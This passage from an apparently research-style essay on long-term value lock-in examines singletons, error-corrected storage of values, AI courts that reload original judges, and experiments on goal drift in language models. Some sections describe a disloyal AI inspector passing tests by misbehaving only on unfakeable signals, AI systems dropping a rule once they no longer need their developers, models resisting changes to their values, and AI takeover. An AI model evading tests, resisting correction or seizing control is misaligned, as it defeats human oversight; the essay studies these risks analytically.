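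Hanson denies that immortality leads to a takeover, because bacteria compete all the time, and until recently biologists thought of individual bacteria as immortal. He also denies that immortality makes values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" although it never ages. The only scenario in MacAskill's book that seems to him even close to adequate is "foom", in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long been sceptical of it.

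Hanson thinks MacAskill's remedies are dangerous as well. MacAskill wanted institutions that could hold back competition between values and give humanity centuries to reflect. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do that might freeze values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through open competition.

Hanson is right that living forever isn't enough to make early influence last. But Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on dominance and constant checks against the original values, which firms and cities don't have. A treaty enforced by AI systems wouldn't require foom. Hanson's doubt about takeover is a stronger objection to MacAskill's newer argument that a small lead would grow, and there is now some evidence on how big the leads are.

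### How close the rivals are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI also found that, since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap in cyber capabilities, which would presumably matter more in a struggle for power, was six to seven months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

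Epoch's method can make companies' leads look shorter than they are, which weakens the argument that one developer is unlikely to take over the world. Epoch counts models rather than companies, so a company that overtakes itself appears as a change of leader. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 held the top place for 194 days in total. Epoch also counts any improvement, however small, and some of the changes fall within the margin of error.

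According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. MacAskill's argument is mainly about countries and alliances, so the comparison between countries is the more relevant one.

Whether a seven-month lead is decisive depends on the shape of growth. If capability doubles every seven months, a country seven months behind always has half the leader's capability. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, capability would become infinite on some date if the pattern continued. A country that stays seven months behind would then have 92 per cent of the leader's capability seven years before that date, half seven months before, and an eighth one month before.

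Real growth would hit limits long before the end of such a curve, and turning clever software into factories and weapons takes time. The follower might also steal the leader's work, or threaten war before it fell too far behind. So the Epoch figures are strong evidence against a sudden takeover by one company if progress stays steady, but much weaker evidence if progress accelerates sharply, which nobody has shown it will. A singleton in the next few decades seems possible but not the obvious default, and one that formed slowly, through treaties or mergers, would not depend on anyone having a lead.

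### How long it could hold

A lasting singleton could still change its values. A democratic world republic could repeal the rule against suffering minds after any election, and a dictator could change his mind, although MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect because nobody can make him defend his views. Neither would have rivals to cause such changes, but drift and reflection still could. To prevent this, the singleton would have to store its values exactly and check its officials against them, as the next section discusses.

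Distance is another difficulty. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony at one edge would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from a government at the other. A civilisation that wanted only to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring systems, a few light years apart, and stay in touch. But it would have to prevent anyone else from leaving to settle the rest of the galaxy.

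If a single world power spread across the galaxy, each colony would have to govern itself. Suppose settlers advance ten light years at a time, and each new colony has a one in 10,000 chance of abandoning an inherited rule and passing that change on to the colonies it founds. After 10,000 steps, only about 37 per cent of the colonies at the far edge would still have the rule. The share would be lower if colonies without the rule expanded faster, since they would reach new stars first and selection would again favour them. Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry the same unchanging values and agreed procedures for settling differences if two branches met again. Such colonies would form a singleton only in Bostrom's sense of many agents with common values, and would depend entirely on those values being copied perfectly.

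Competition can also return inside the singleton. Tomasik contrasts the cells of a body, which follow the instructions in their shared DNA, with the members of a nation, who compete in markets, politics and the search for status. Two departments of a world government might run similar factories, and one might secretly use suffering minds to raise its output by 1 per cent. If the government rewards output, that department will get a bigger budget and its managers will be promoted. The government could pay for inspectors, since it has no rival to keep up with, but they would form another department with its own ambitions.

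A singleton's mistakes may be harder to correct. Bostrom notes that when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A singleton has no other states around it, so none of this can happen. He suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, though that would bring back some of the competition it had ended. Natural disasters seem less of a threat. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation spread over the Earth could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun.

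Even a perfectly stable singleton might eventually meet an alien civilisation as strong as itself or stronger. Hanson expects this in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues cite a model in which the first sighting of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens common. The outcome of a meeting would depend partly on whether territory is easier to hold than to take.

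How much this matters depends on the comparison. If intelligent life could last a trillion years, a billion is a thousandth of that, which would hardly meet MacAskill's condition for persistence. But one nullifying event in a billion years is a far lower rate than the limit in either of Tarsney's models, and for the group, a billion years without factories full of suffering minds would be a great success.

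### Getting there before the rule is gone

Finnveden and colleagues point out that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, a society that lasts long enough should be expected to end up in one. This uses Schwitzgebel's reasoning against him, because small yearly chances of permanence add up just as small chances of loss do. But a singleton can help the group only if it forms before the group's influence has vanished.

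Suppose, as in Schwitzgebel's example, that the rule has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing each century, or about 0.7 per cent a year. If a singleton has a 0.5 per cent chance of forming each year, the chance that it forms while the rule is still in force is 42 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year that chance is 13 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is about 1.4 per cent. In all three cases a singleton is practically certain to form within a million years. Someone can therefore agree with Bostrom that a singleton will eventually form and still think that the group's work will wash out.

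The new power must also adopt the rule, and it might have no reason to. The country that pulls ahead may never have signed the treaty. Plotters who seize a government can ignore its promises, and an AI system that takes over would keep only the promises that suited its goals. The group can improve its odds by working with the states and developers most likely to lead, though it has to guess which ones will.

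It would be risky to wait and lobby the winner instead. MacAskill thinks the point of no return may come well before anyone has the tools to fix values permanently, because a power that is secure for its first ten years can use them to stay secure afterwards. He thinks the US Founding Fathers might turn out to have shaped the distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems then enforce institutions based on liberal ideas. Their influence would have lasted because it reached the winner, though it could have been lost during the more than two centuries before that. Founders with equally lasting ideas would leave no such mark if their country fell behind in the race.

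### A stable power that is indifferent to suffering

A singleton that forms and lasts might still permit exactly what the group wanted to forbid. Bostrom allows that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and even a neutral one could permit it. Althaus and Gloor's point that indifference is enough to cause suffering applies to a singleton too, so its ruler need not be cruel. A later section covers the danger of cruel rulers.

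Most of the problems that Bostrom hopes a singleton would solve involve powerful agents harming each other, as in arms races or a wasteful race to settle space. A singleton could solve all of these and, like the agreements between competitors discussed earlier, do nothing for minds whose suffering suits everyone in power.

A singleton has one advantage over a competitive world. If the rule costs 1 per cent of output, a singleton can pay that forever, because no rival is growing faster. Even a mild concern for suffering is enough, as long as the singleton thinks it is worth 1 per cent of output. But if it has no such concern, the absence of rivals makes things worse, because no other state can boycott it, shelter escaped minds or show its citizens a better way of doing things.

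Suppose a permanent singleton is certain to form, and the chance that it will keep the rule is 25 per cent without the group and 30 per cent with it. The group has then raised the chance by five percentage points for as long as the singleton lasts, which is far more than it could hope for if its influence halved every century. Even with the group's work, the singleton has a 70 per cent chance of not keeping the rule, and the factories would then be as permanent as the rule would have been. If the group's work had never reached those who formed the singleton, both chances would be 25 per cent, however stable the singleton was.

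These odds are a reason for the group to prefer a treaty among many powers to a victory by one of them. A party that cares moderately about suffering may get a treaty clause about it in exchange for something the others want more. MacAskill thinks the world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could lead to much more being fixed later. A rule against suffering minds could be one of those norms. The group would then have to get its definition of a mind right before enforcement became permanent, or leave some safe way to correct it. The group would also have helped create the kind of central power that Hanson warns about, and a power strong enough to enforce the rule on everyone could also abolish it.

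## The reply from exact storage and copying of values

A power with no rivals could still lose the group's rule against suffering minds by accident, as small misreadings accumulated. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that digital systems needn't make such mistakes. They think that once AGI exists, people could preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information, and could build institutions from AI systems that would faithfully pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

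Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that a record of the values can be preserved than that powerful systems can be made to act on it.

### Storing a mind instead of a text

The Bible still influences people thousands of years after it was written, but nobody can ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. The group's treaty would have the same problem. Suppose that in 500 years engineers grow a machine from living tissue and computer chips, and it recoils from damage but never reports distress. The words "minds that suffer" wouldn't settle whether the rule covers it, and the people who chose them would be dead.

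Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in a mind that can answer questions. The mind could be an emulation, which is a digital copy of one drafter's brain, or an AI system that spent a long time discussing with the drafters how the rule should apply in a wide variety of difficult cases. The AI system could keep a huge amount of data about the drafters and use it to predict what they would have said about the tissue machine. Either kind of mind would be a computer file, so anyone who can preserve a file for a million years can preserve the values in it.

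### Copies and majority votes

Random faults corrupt files, and the basic remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and overwrite any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies fail in the same interval. The chance of exactly three failures is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², and adding the chances of four and five gives a total of about one in 100,000.

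With daily checks, five such copies would last about 280 years on average, which isn't long enough for the group. But each extra pair of copies makes failure many times rarer. Thirteen copies would have a 99.4 per cent chance of getting through a million years of daily checks, and 23 copies would have a 99.96 per cent chance of getting through a trillion years.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single unprotected bit then has only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. If engineers store each bit three times and correct it by majority vote every day, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up about two million errors over the billion years. If they store each bit five times, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact.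 Other error-correcting codes need less extra storage than plain repetition.

A mind has to run as well as be stored, so errors in computation matter too. Engineers can break a computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

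Fires and earthquakes destroy whole computers, so the copies should also be far apart. If each of five sites has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any day, and staff replace lost data within a day, the chance that all five sites ever fail together in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage. Storing every file this way would be a heavy burden for a civilisation, but the group's rule requires it only for the few minds that interpret the rule.

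### Faults that copies share

These calculations assume that copies fail independently. Suppose instead that each copy still has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, but that one in a hundred of those faults hits every copy at once. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong at any one check.

| Copies | All faults independent | One fault in 100 shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
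| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared faults occur once in 10,000 checks, so the majority fails at least that often however many copies there are. With daily checks, the record would last about 27 years on average for either nine copies or nine thousand.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that errors aren't independent in large accidents, such as a meteor destroying all of a computer's data at once. They answer that such events are rare and easy to notice, so people can restore one site's data from the others. This would repair the damage from a meteor, but not from a flaw in the program that compares the copies, or from an attacker who uses the same trick at every site. They allow for this, since they claim only that nothing short of a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy well-separated copies.

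Shared faults are a bigger problem when the copies are minds making judgements. If five identical judges hear the same misleading argument in the same words, they will probably all accept it, and their unanimous vote is no better evidence than one judge's opinion. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend using majority votes only to guard against errors that are effectively random, and would give the judges slightly different backgrounds.

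Copying also preserves any mistakes made at the start. If the drafters thought that only animals with brains could suffer, and the stored judge learned this from them, error correction would protect that mistake just as well as the rest of the rule.

For the group, this answers part of Schwitzgebel's challenge, because error correction is a good reason to expect a very low hazard rate for the record itself. Error correction doesn't show whether anyone will keep acting on the record.

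### Consulting the original

MacAskill describes, in Forethought's essay on path dependence, how a dominant power could use stored minds to keep a constitution in force:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by building all police and military machines to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
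3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily work, which change as they learn, still have the goals they started with.

He compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The constitution could be long and complicated and could include the group's rule.

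If the tissue machine came before such a court, officials would load a fresh copy of the original judge. This copy would not have drifted, but it would know nothing about the previous 500 years, and the way officials explained the case could influence its verdict. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests loading many copies, giving each one the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions. If the verdict depends on the order, the judges have a reason to distrust it.

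Another sign of drift is that a judge who knows little about the case hears a fair summary of a better-informed judge's reasoning and is sure it breaks a rule they both meant to keep. This test is hard to use, because a short summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible. Finnveden and colleagues say that the less-informed judge should have a very high bar for objecting, or that "fair summary" should be strictly defined.

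The court can't reload its judges for every routine decision. An inspector that visits factories has to remember what it has seen, and the longer it works, the more chances it has to drift. Officials could reset inspectors to a tested state as often as the work allows. Those that need long memories could work under supervisors who see less of the detail but can stop anything disastrous. Officials could also test inspectors in simulated emergencies that look real.

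A disloyal inspector might pass every test by misbehaving only when it saw something no tester could fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Officials would have to watch the inspector closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or examine its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote large resources to the task could eventually build AI systems transparent enough to examine in this way. They note that researchers have worked out in great detail how a small part of one neural network works. People couldn't spend that much time on every part of a large network, but AI tools might make the work practical.

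If the judges still couldn't agree, the court could pick an option that was clearly not catastrophic and stop considering the argument that divided them. For the tissue machine, this would be easy, because the court could forbid anyone to build it. A court that feared drift more could ban philosophical inquiry or halt new technology altogether. But these measures would also stop the judges from learning that a machine they had already permitted suffered.

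The safeguards might break the rule. Finnveden and colleagues warn that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter. They think it may be possible to design systems that such treatment doesn't harm. The group would need to know whether such a design had worked before it staffed a court with thousands of copied minds and put them through staged emergencies to protect other minds from suffering.

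### Rulers and successors who don't change

Values could also last without a court if the people who hold them never died. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted indefinitely. A cure for human ageing would have a similar effect, since the people in power when it arrived could still be in power a million years later.

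As Hanson argued, people who live a long time can still change their minds, but a long life does avoid the handover to successors with other views. MacAskill's second mechanism lets the old values survive that handover, so nobody has to live forever. Developers will be able to choose the preferences of AI systems, which will probably make up most new minds, and with enough technology parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too.

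MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances when older scientists die and newer ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designs the next one to share its opinions could end that progress without any dictator. The important thing for the group would then be how most people regarded artificial minds when they began designing their successors. Millions of separate choices would pass on the common attitude, whether that was concern for those minds as part of ordinary decency or the belief that machines feel nothing.

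People may also learn to change their own minds precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence, or an extremist could prove her loyalty by making her preference for her party permanent. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might face pressure to do something similar, perhaps by making themselves permanently unable to tolerate views that their community finds abhorrent. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would also be unlikely to undo the choice.

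Of MacAskill's mechanisms, self-modification does the most to stop people changing their values through reflection, because they give up the ability to be convinced by contrary arguments. It is a risky way to secure the group's rule. Someone who made an unshakeable commitment to protecting "minds that suffer" would still need to be able to revise their beliefs about which minds those are. If they fixed those beliefs too, they could never correct them. Self-modification of this kind would require understanding brains and AI systems far better than anyone does now.

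### Keeping the words but losing the behaviour

Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard, mainly because a complex system may not store its goals in one place. He describes the human brain as competing impulses and modules whose strength rises and falls, and he thinks future AI may also consist of many interacting parts. The goals of a whole society would then emerge from how its parts interact, so nobody could preserve them by protecting a single file.

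The main limit on the argument from error correction is that an AI system's goals may not be cleanly separate from its knowledge and skills. If they were, the system could learn forever without changing its goals, and copying the file of goals would be enough to preserve them. The court, the inspectors and the tests would be mostly unnecessary. But *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and that the same may be true of AGI. In that case, learning new facts and skills might sometimes shift the system's values.

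Error correction can't prevent this, because it only ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. An inspector that spends 200 years ruling on borderline factories might gradually come to see them as normal, even if its memory holds exactly what its program and experience should have produced and it can still recite the treaty perfectly. Words can also change their meaning. If the inspector adopts a new scientific theory in which nothing corresponds neatly to "suffering", it may be unclear how to apply the old rule.

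Tomasik also points out that computers make goals easier to change. Human brains evolve slowly, and he thinks this is partly why some core values turn up in every culture. Engineers can redesign an AI system's goals and structure much faster. He expects AGI to speed up drift rather than end it, unless there are vigorous efforts to preserve goals.

Keeping a human in charge wouldn't solve the problem either, in his view. It would be hard to give an AI system exactly the right motivation to consult her, and she might not understand its questions. Voters already struggle to judge complicated policies, and a galaxy full of fast digital minds would be much harder to follow.

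Finnveden and colleagues can answer several of these points. Their institution can tolerate some AI systems' goals drifting, as long as it detects the drift and replaces those systems. They would have a central court interpret the rule and check only that everyone else intends to obey the court, which is simpler than checking that thousands of inspectors have the same complex values. This would also deal with goals that emerge from the interaction of many parts, as long as the court controlled the parts. AI systems that are easy to edit are also easy to restore to an earlier version. And the court could consist of AI judges or emulations able to learn whatever a case required, whereas Tomasik's human adviser would not understand the case.

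Their answers assume that someone makes the vigorous efforts Tomasik has in mind, and that the institution controls everything that could threaten it. They don't claim to have found every source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. For a trillion years, leaving aliens aside, they think a stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they put the probability that it is possible at 20 per cent or more.

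An AI system with stable goals would usually help to protect them. Tomasik quotes a 2008 argument by the researcher Stephen Omohundro that an agent that loves books would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from changing it into one that enjoys burning them, because by its present standards the result would be terrible. But an AI would protect only what it valued for its own sake. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long an AI's control might last, describes an AI that keeps the world in some state only as a means to a deeper goal. As it became more intelligent, it might become more willing to end that state because it had found a better way to achieve the goal. Similarly, an AI that followed the group's rule only to please its developers might abandon the rule once it no longer needed them.

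### Errors over many self-improvements

An AI system that keeps improving itself faces a version of Schwitzgebel's compounding losses. In a 2014 exchange that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky told the writer Waser that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is "guaranteed to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications", because each change carries its own chance of failure. If that chance were one in a million, a billion changes would produce about 1,000 failures on average, and the probability of having none would be about one in 10^434. He thought proofs would give the AI a chance of succeeding, rather than a guarantee, if its designers got everything else right.

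Waser suspected that the easier it is to prove things about a system, the less able that system is to learn without limits. Tomasik agrees and adds that AGI seems most likely to come from messy learning systems that are hard to interpret. A less intelligent system may also be unable to verify a more intelligent successor, since it can't predict everything the successor will think of. If several AI systems are competing, each may have to improve quickly even if doing so makes it preserve its goals less reliably.

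Even without proof, auditing can keep failures from accumulating, because a failure does lasting damage only if nobody notices it and restores an earlier version. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million per change, and auditors miss one failure in a thousand. The chance of getting through a billion changes without an unnoticed failure is then 37 per cent. If they miss one failure in a million, it is 99.9 per cent. But auditors who are copies of the system they audit may share its blind spots, and an error that none of them could see would pass every audit.

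Another solution in *AGI and Lock-in* is for the institution to stop improving its AI systems. The paper's argument requires only AI about as capable as humans, and an institution that kept using the same models would never have to judge a mind more intelligent than its auditors. If it wanted better models, it could make each one only slightly more capable than the last and have several auditors with more computing power check the new model's decisions. But an institution can stop only if it has no serious rivals. Otherwise, Tomasik's worry about haste stands, and the institution would have to hope that its rule survived many rushed upgrades.

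### Experiments with assigned goals

Today's language models offer a small test of whether AI systems keep the goals they are given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the model invested in. In each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the model could buy and sell stocks. The researchers compared the share of the budget that went to stocks that suited the goal with the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

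In one experiment, four models received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful competitors for 30 quarters, but no message told them to change their goal. When the goal was profit and the messages favoured low emissions, the models' scores were between 0.51 and 0.93. With the goals reversed, they were between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores were much lower when the instructions said that the assigned goal was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one, so careful drafting can evidently matter, at least over 30 quarters.

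The models had more trouble changing course. In another experiment, they were instructed to pursue profit for a while, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to the original goal. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no measured drift in its new investments in any of 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

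To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, and most models drifted much less. When they left the messages in place but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. They conclude that the models were probably copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

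In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, running each experiment ten times. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept almost perfectly to its goal for 30 quarters. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift and made it worse over the next ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the instructions. So a model can pick up drift from a weaker model just by reading the record of its actions.

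If officials gave a freshly loaded judge the complete files of an inspector that had drifted, the judge might adopt the inspector's habits instead of spotting them. Finnveden and colleagues' advice to tell the judge only what it needs to know therefore seems sensible. But a judge that saw too little might miss the drift, so officials would have to decide how much to leave out.

In a third experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions themselves from seeking profit to keeping emissions low after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, even though they had the new instructions, free of errors, in front of them throughout. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched. For the group, an AI that ignores a corrected definition of a suffering mind could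 be as harmful as one that ignores the original rule.

Both studies tested goals that came from instructions, and neither trained the models further during the test. A rule that developers train into an AI system might last longer than an instruction, or it might change each time the system learns something new. Arike and colleagues leave this question to future work. They cite research by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. That suggests that some AI systems may protect the values they learned in training, but it doesn't measure how well those values hold up after a thousand more rounds of training.

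### From a few years to a million

The experiments cover very short periods compared with those the group cares about. Thirty quarters is seven and a half simulated years, which the model gets through in one continuous session. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs without a bad investment each included ten quarters after the change of goal, or 2,400 in total. If the chance of drifting was the same in every quarter, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it was below about one in 800 per quarter. At that rate, the model would have a 29 per cent chance of lasting 250 years and practically no chance of lasting 10,000.

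Researchers would need about 17 million quarters without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a model had at least an even chance of lasting a million years. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. A trading simulation with two opposed goals includes nothing like the tissue machine or a new theory of suffering, which are the sort of events most likely to change how an AI applies the rule.

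The failures in these experiments are also only weak evidence that institutions can't last. The experiments didn't include resets, supervision or majority voting, which *AGI and Lock-in* relies on to correct the drift it predicts in individual systems. A more relevant experiment would let some agents drift, then measure how often fresh copies of the original detected the drift and whether different copies missed the same cases. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, agrees that digital error correction could keep values intact for a very long time, but says that nobody has explicitly worked on this since *AGI and Lock-in* raised it.

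Formation Research wants to weaken this kind of stability because it could preserve bad values as well as good ones. Its proposals include adding random noise to an AI system's internal settings and building in regular restarts, so that no system can keep control indefinitely. However, Finnveden and colleagues also recommend restarts as a way to keep values stable. A restart would end a harmful regime only if someone else could act before the system came back, and an institution with copies running all over the world would leave no such opportunity.

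## The reply from lasting shares of power and effects that grow

Exact copying of values helps whoever has the power to act on them, which could be many groups rather than a single ruler. Each group might keep its own values and its own share of the world's resources. The group that won the rule against suffering minds could then have influence for as long as it held even a small share, possibly forever.

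### Influence in proportion to wealth

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano (2014) argues in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives could matter for far longer.

He starts from a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls resources this year controls what they produce next year. If every owner reinvested everything, total resources would grow and each owner's share would stay the same. Some owners spend instead, so their share falls until extremely patient owners have nearly everything, and after that the shares barely change. A group that then had 1 per cent of all resources could expect to have 1 per cent in the distant future too.

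The real economy doesn't work like this, and Christiano thinks that is mainly because its most important resource is people. If 1 per cent of this generation share someone's values, nothing ensures that 1 per cent of the next generation will. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 per cent of the world's income, because most income goes to workers. Governments may tax or confiscate even that. Owners also die, and they rarely find managers who share their exact goals.

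Machines that can do all human work might remove these obstacles. Owners could decide what their machines value. Someone with 1 per cent of capital would own about 1 per cent of the machine workers, and so collect 1 per cent of the wages as well. A machine with its owner's exact values could manage the estate, and copies of it could go on doing so indefinitely. Christiano is more tentative about taxation. He suggests that machines may win political representation, and that if 1 per cent of them share an owner's values, politics needn't reduce the influence of those values. This is awkward for the group, because factory owners who design their workers' values could build minds that suffer and still vote to keep the factory open.

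Christiano calls the result a "crystallization of influence" and finds it plausible but far from certain. He also warns that much of the influence might pass to machines with alien values before the shares settle.

### Luck, upheaval and coalitions

Tomasik objects that investors earn different returns, since some buy stock in Google and others in Pets.com, an online pet shop that failed. They could all invest in the whole market, but some would still bet more heavily on the winners, and some influence comes from chance, such as having gone to college with a future president. When a commenter made a similar point, Christiano agreed that his argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation".

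The same is true of random drift among copied AI systems, but the swings can be much wider when investors take big risks. Suppose the group stakes its whole share of 1 per cent on a fair double-or-nothing bet, six times in a row. It has a 1 in 64 chance of ending up with 64 per cent of the world's resources, and otherwise it ends up with nothing. Its expected share stays at 1 per cent throughout.

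Wars and revolutions are another problem for lasting shares of power. Tomasik notes that almost every political institution that once looked robust has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union, and property rights may fall with the institutions that enforce them. Christiano thinks a disaster could wipe out half of all capitalists at random without changing anyone's expected share. Tomasik replies that wars don't strike at random, since people with similar values live near one another, and Germany suffered losses in the Second World War partly because of its regime's values.

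Coalitions can also target one group's share. Christiano accepts that if everyone else coordinated to stamp out a value that 10 per cent of people held, the model would fail, with or without AI. Tomasik sees ordinary redistribution from the rich as a milder version of the same thing. A group with 1 per cent is probably too small to alarm anyone, unless it tries to dictate how others run their factories.

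Despite these objections, someone who can't predict which coalitions will form or who will win the wars should still expect values that have more power now to have more power later. Tomasik accepts this as long as the competing values stay fixed, but he is more troubled that the values might mutate. If nearly all of today's values have vanished in 1,000 years, having more power now doesn't help predict who will have it then. Owners who want a lasting share therefore need to store their values exactly, as much as a world government does.

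### Why territory in space may be easier to hold than to take

An owner could also lose a share through conquest. Conquest would become rare under defence dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. Forethought's essay on path dependence points out that past periods of defence dominance ended when attackers found ways to overcome castles or trenches. But if defence dominance lasted until there was nothing left to invent, a balance of power could last indefinitely. The essay suggests that widespread settlement of space might bring this about.

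In a 2026 talk for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explains the physical reasons, following an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has every useful technology that known physics allows.

The attacker could focus lasers from across its galaxy on one spot in the other. At 10^35 watts, they would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and the defenders would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light years from the Milky Way, so an attacker there would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after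 that light left it, it would end up about 160 billion kilometres from its expected position, or 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Missiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. One travelling at 90 per cent of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives an alert defender plenty of time to respond. A slight push from a laser would make it miss, and would take far less energy than the attacker used to launch it. Invasion ships have to brake before they arrive, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

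Wiblin concludes that a prepared civilisation would be extremely hard to remove from its galaxy, and that an attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain. Each galaxy would therefore belong to whoever settled it first. The most likely exception is an attacker that wants to destroy the other civilisation as an end in itself.

But the defenders in this scenario are safe because they have taken their stars apart for fuel and spread out among billions of habitats that move at random. A civilisation that stayed on planets, or built huge solar collectors around its stars, would be an easy target. Since those collectors may be the most efficient way to use a star, careful owners might grow more slowly than careless ones while there was peace.

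The defender's advantage also shrinks with distance, and Forethought's argument is about star systems. When two stars are five light years apart, the gunners' information is only ten years old by the time the beam lands. The same change of speed moves the habitat about 320,000 kilometres, which is less than the distance to the Moon. The beam would still miss, but the volume the gunners would have to cover is about 10^17 times smaller than it is between galaxies. So a group that owned a whole galaxy would be much safer than one that owned every hundredth star in the Milky Way. The 80 per cent estimate from the reader of Carlsmith's talk seems reasonable for galaxies and rather high for neighbouring stars.

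At shorter range still, the attacker may have the advantage. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative by attacking, and that states should defend themselves there by counterattacking immediately. Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control could limit the danger. This is compatible with Wiblin's conclusion, since rival states today aren't millions of light years apart. But settlers would have to get through a period like the one Kleitz describes before distance could protect them, and one side might take everyone else's share in that time.

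Unknown physics or chain reactions that destroy territory without capturing it might upset all of this. Defenses would matter little to an attacker who could make other people's stars explode and didn't want the stars.

### The first division of the stars

If territory in space is easy to hold, how people first divide it could matter forever. Owners might sell or give away some stars later, but Forethought's essay argues that even the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. If settlers could keep whatever they reached, the most powerful groups at the start would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the rich. Governments might instead agree on a principled scheme, but any mistakes in it could be permanent.

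The division could come soon after an intelligence explosion, because the launches would need little of the Sun's energy. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home.

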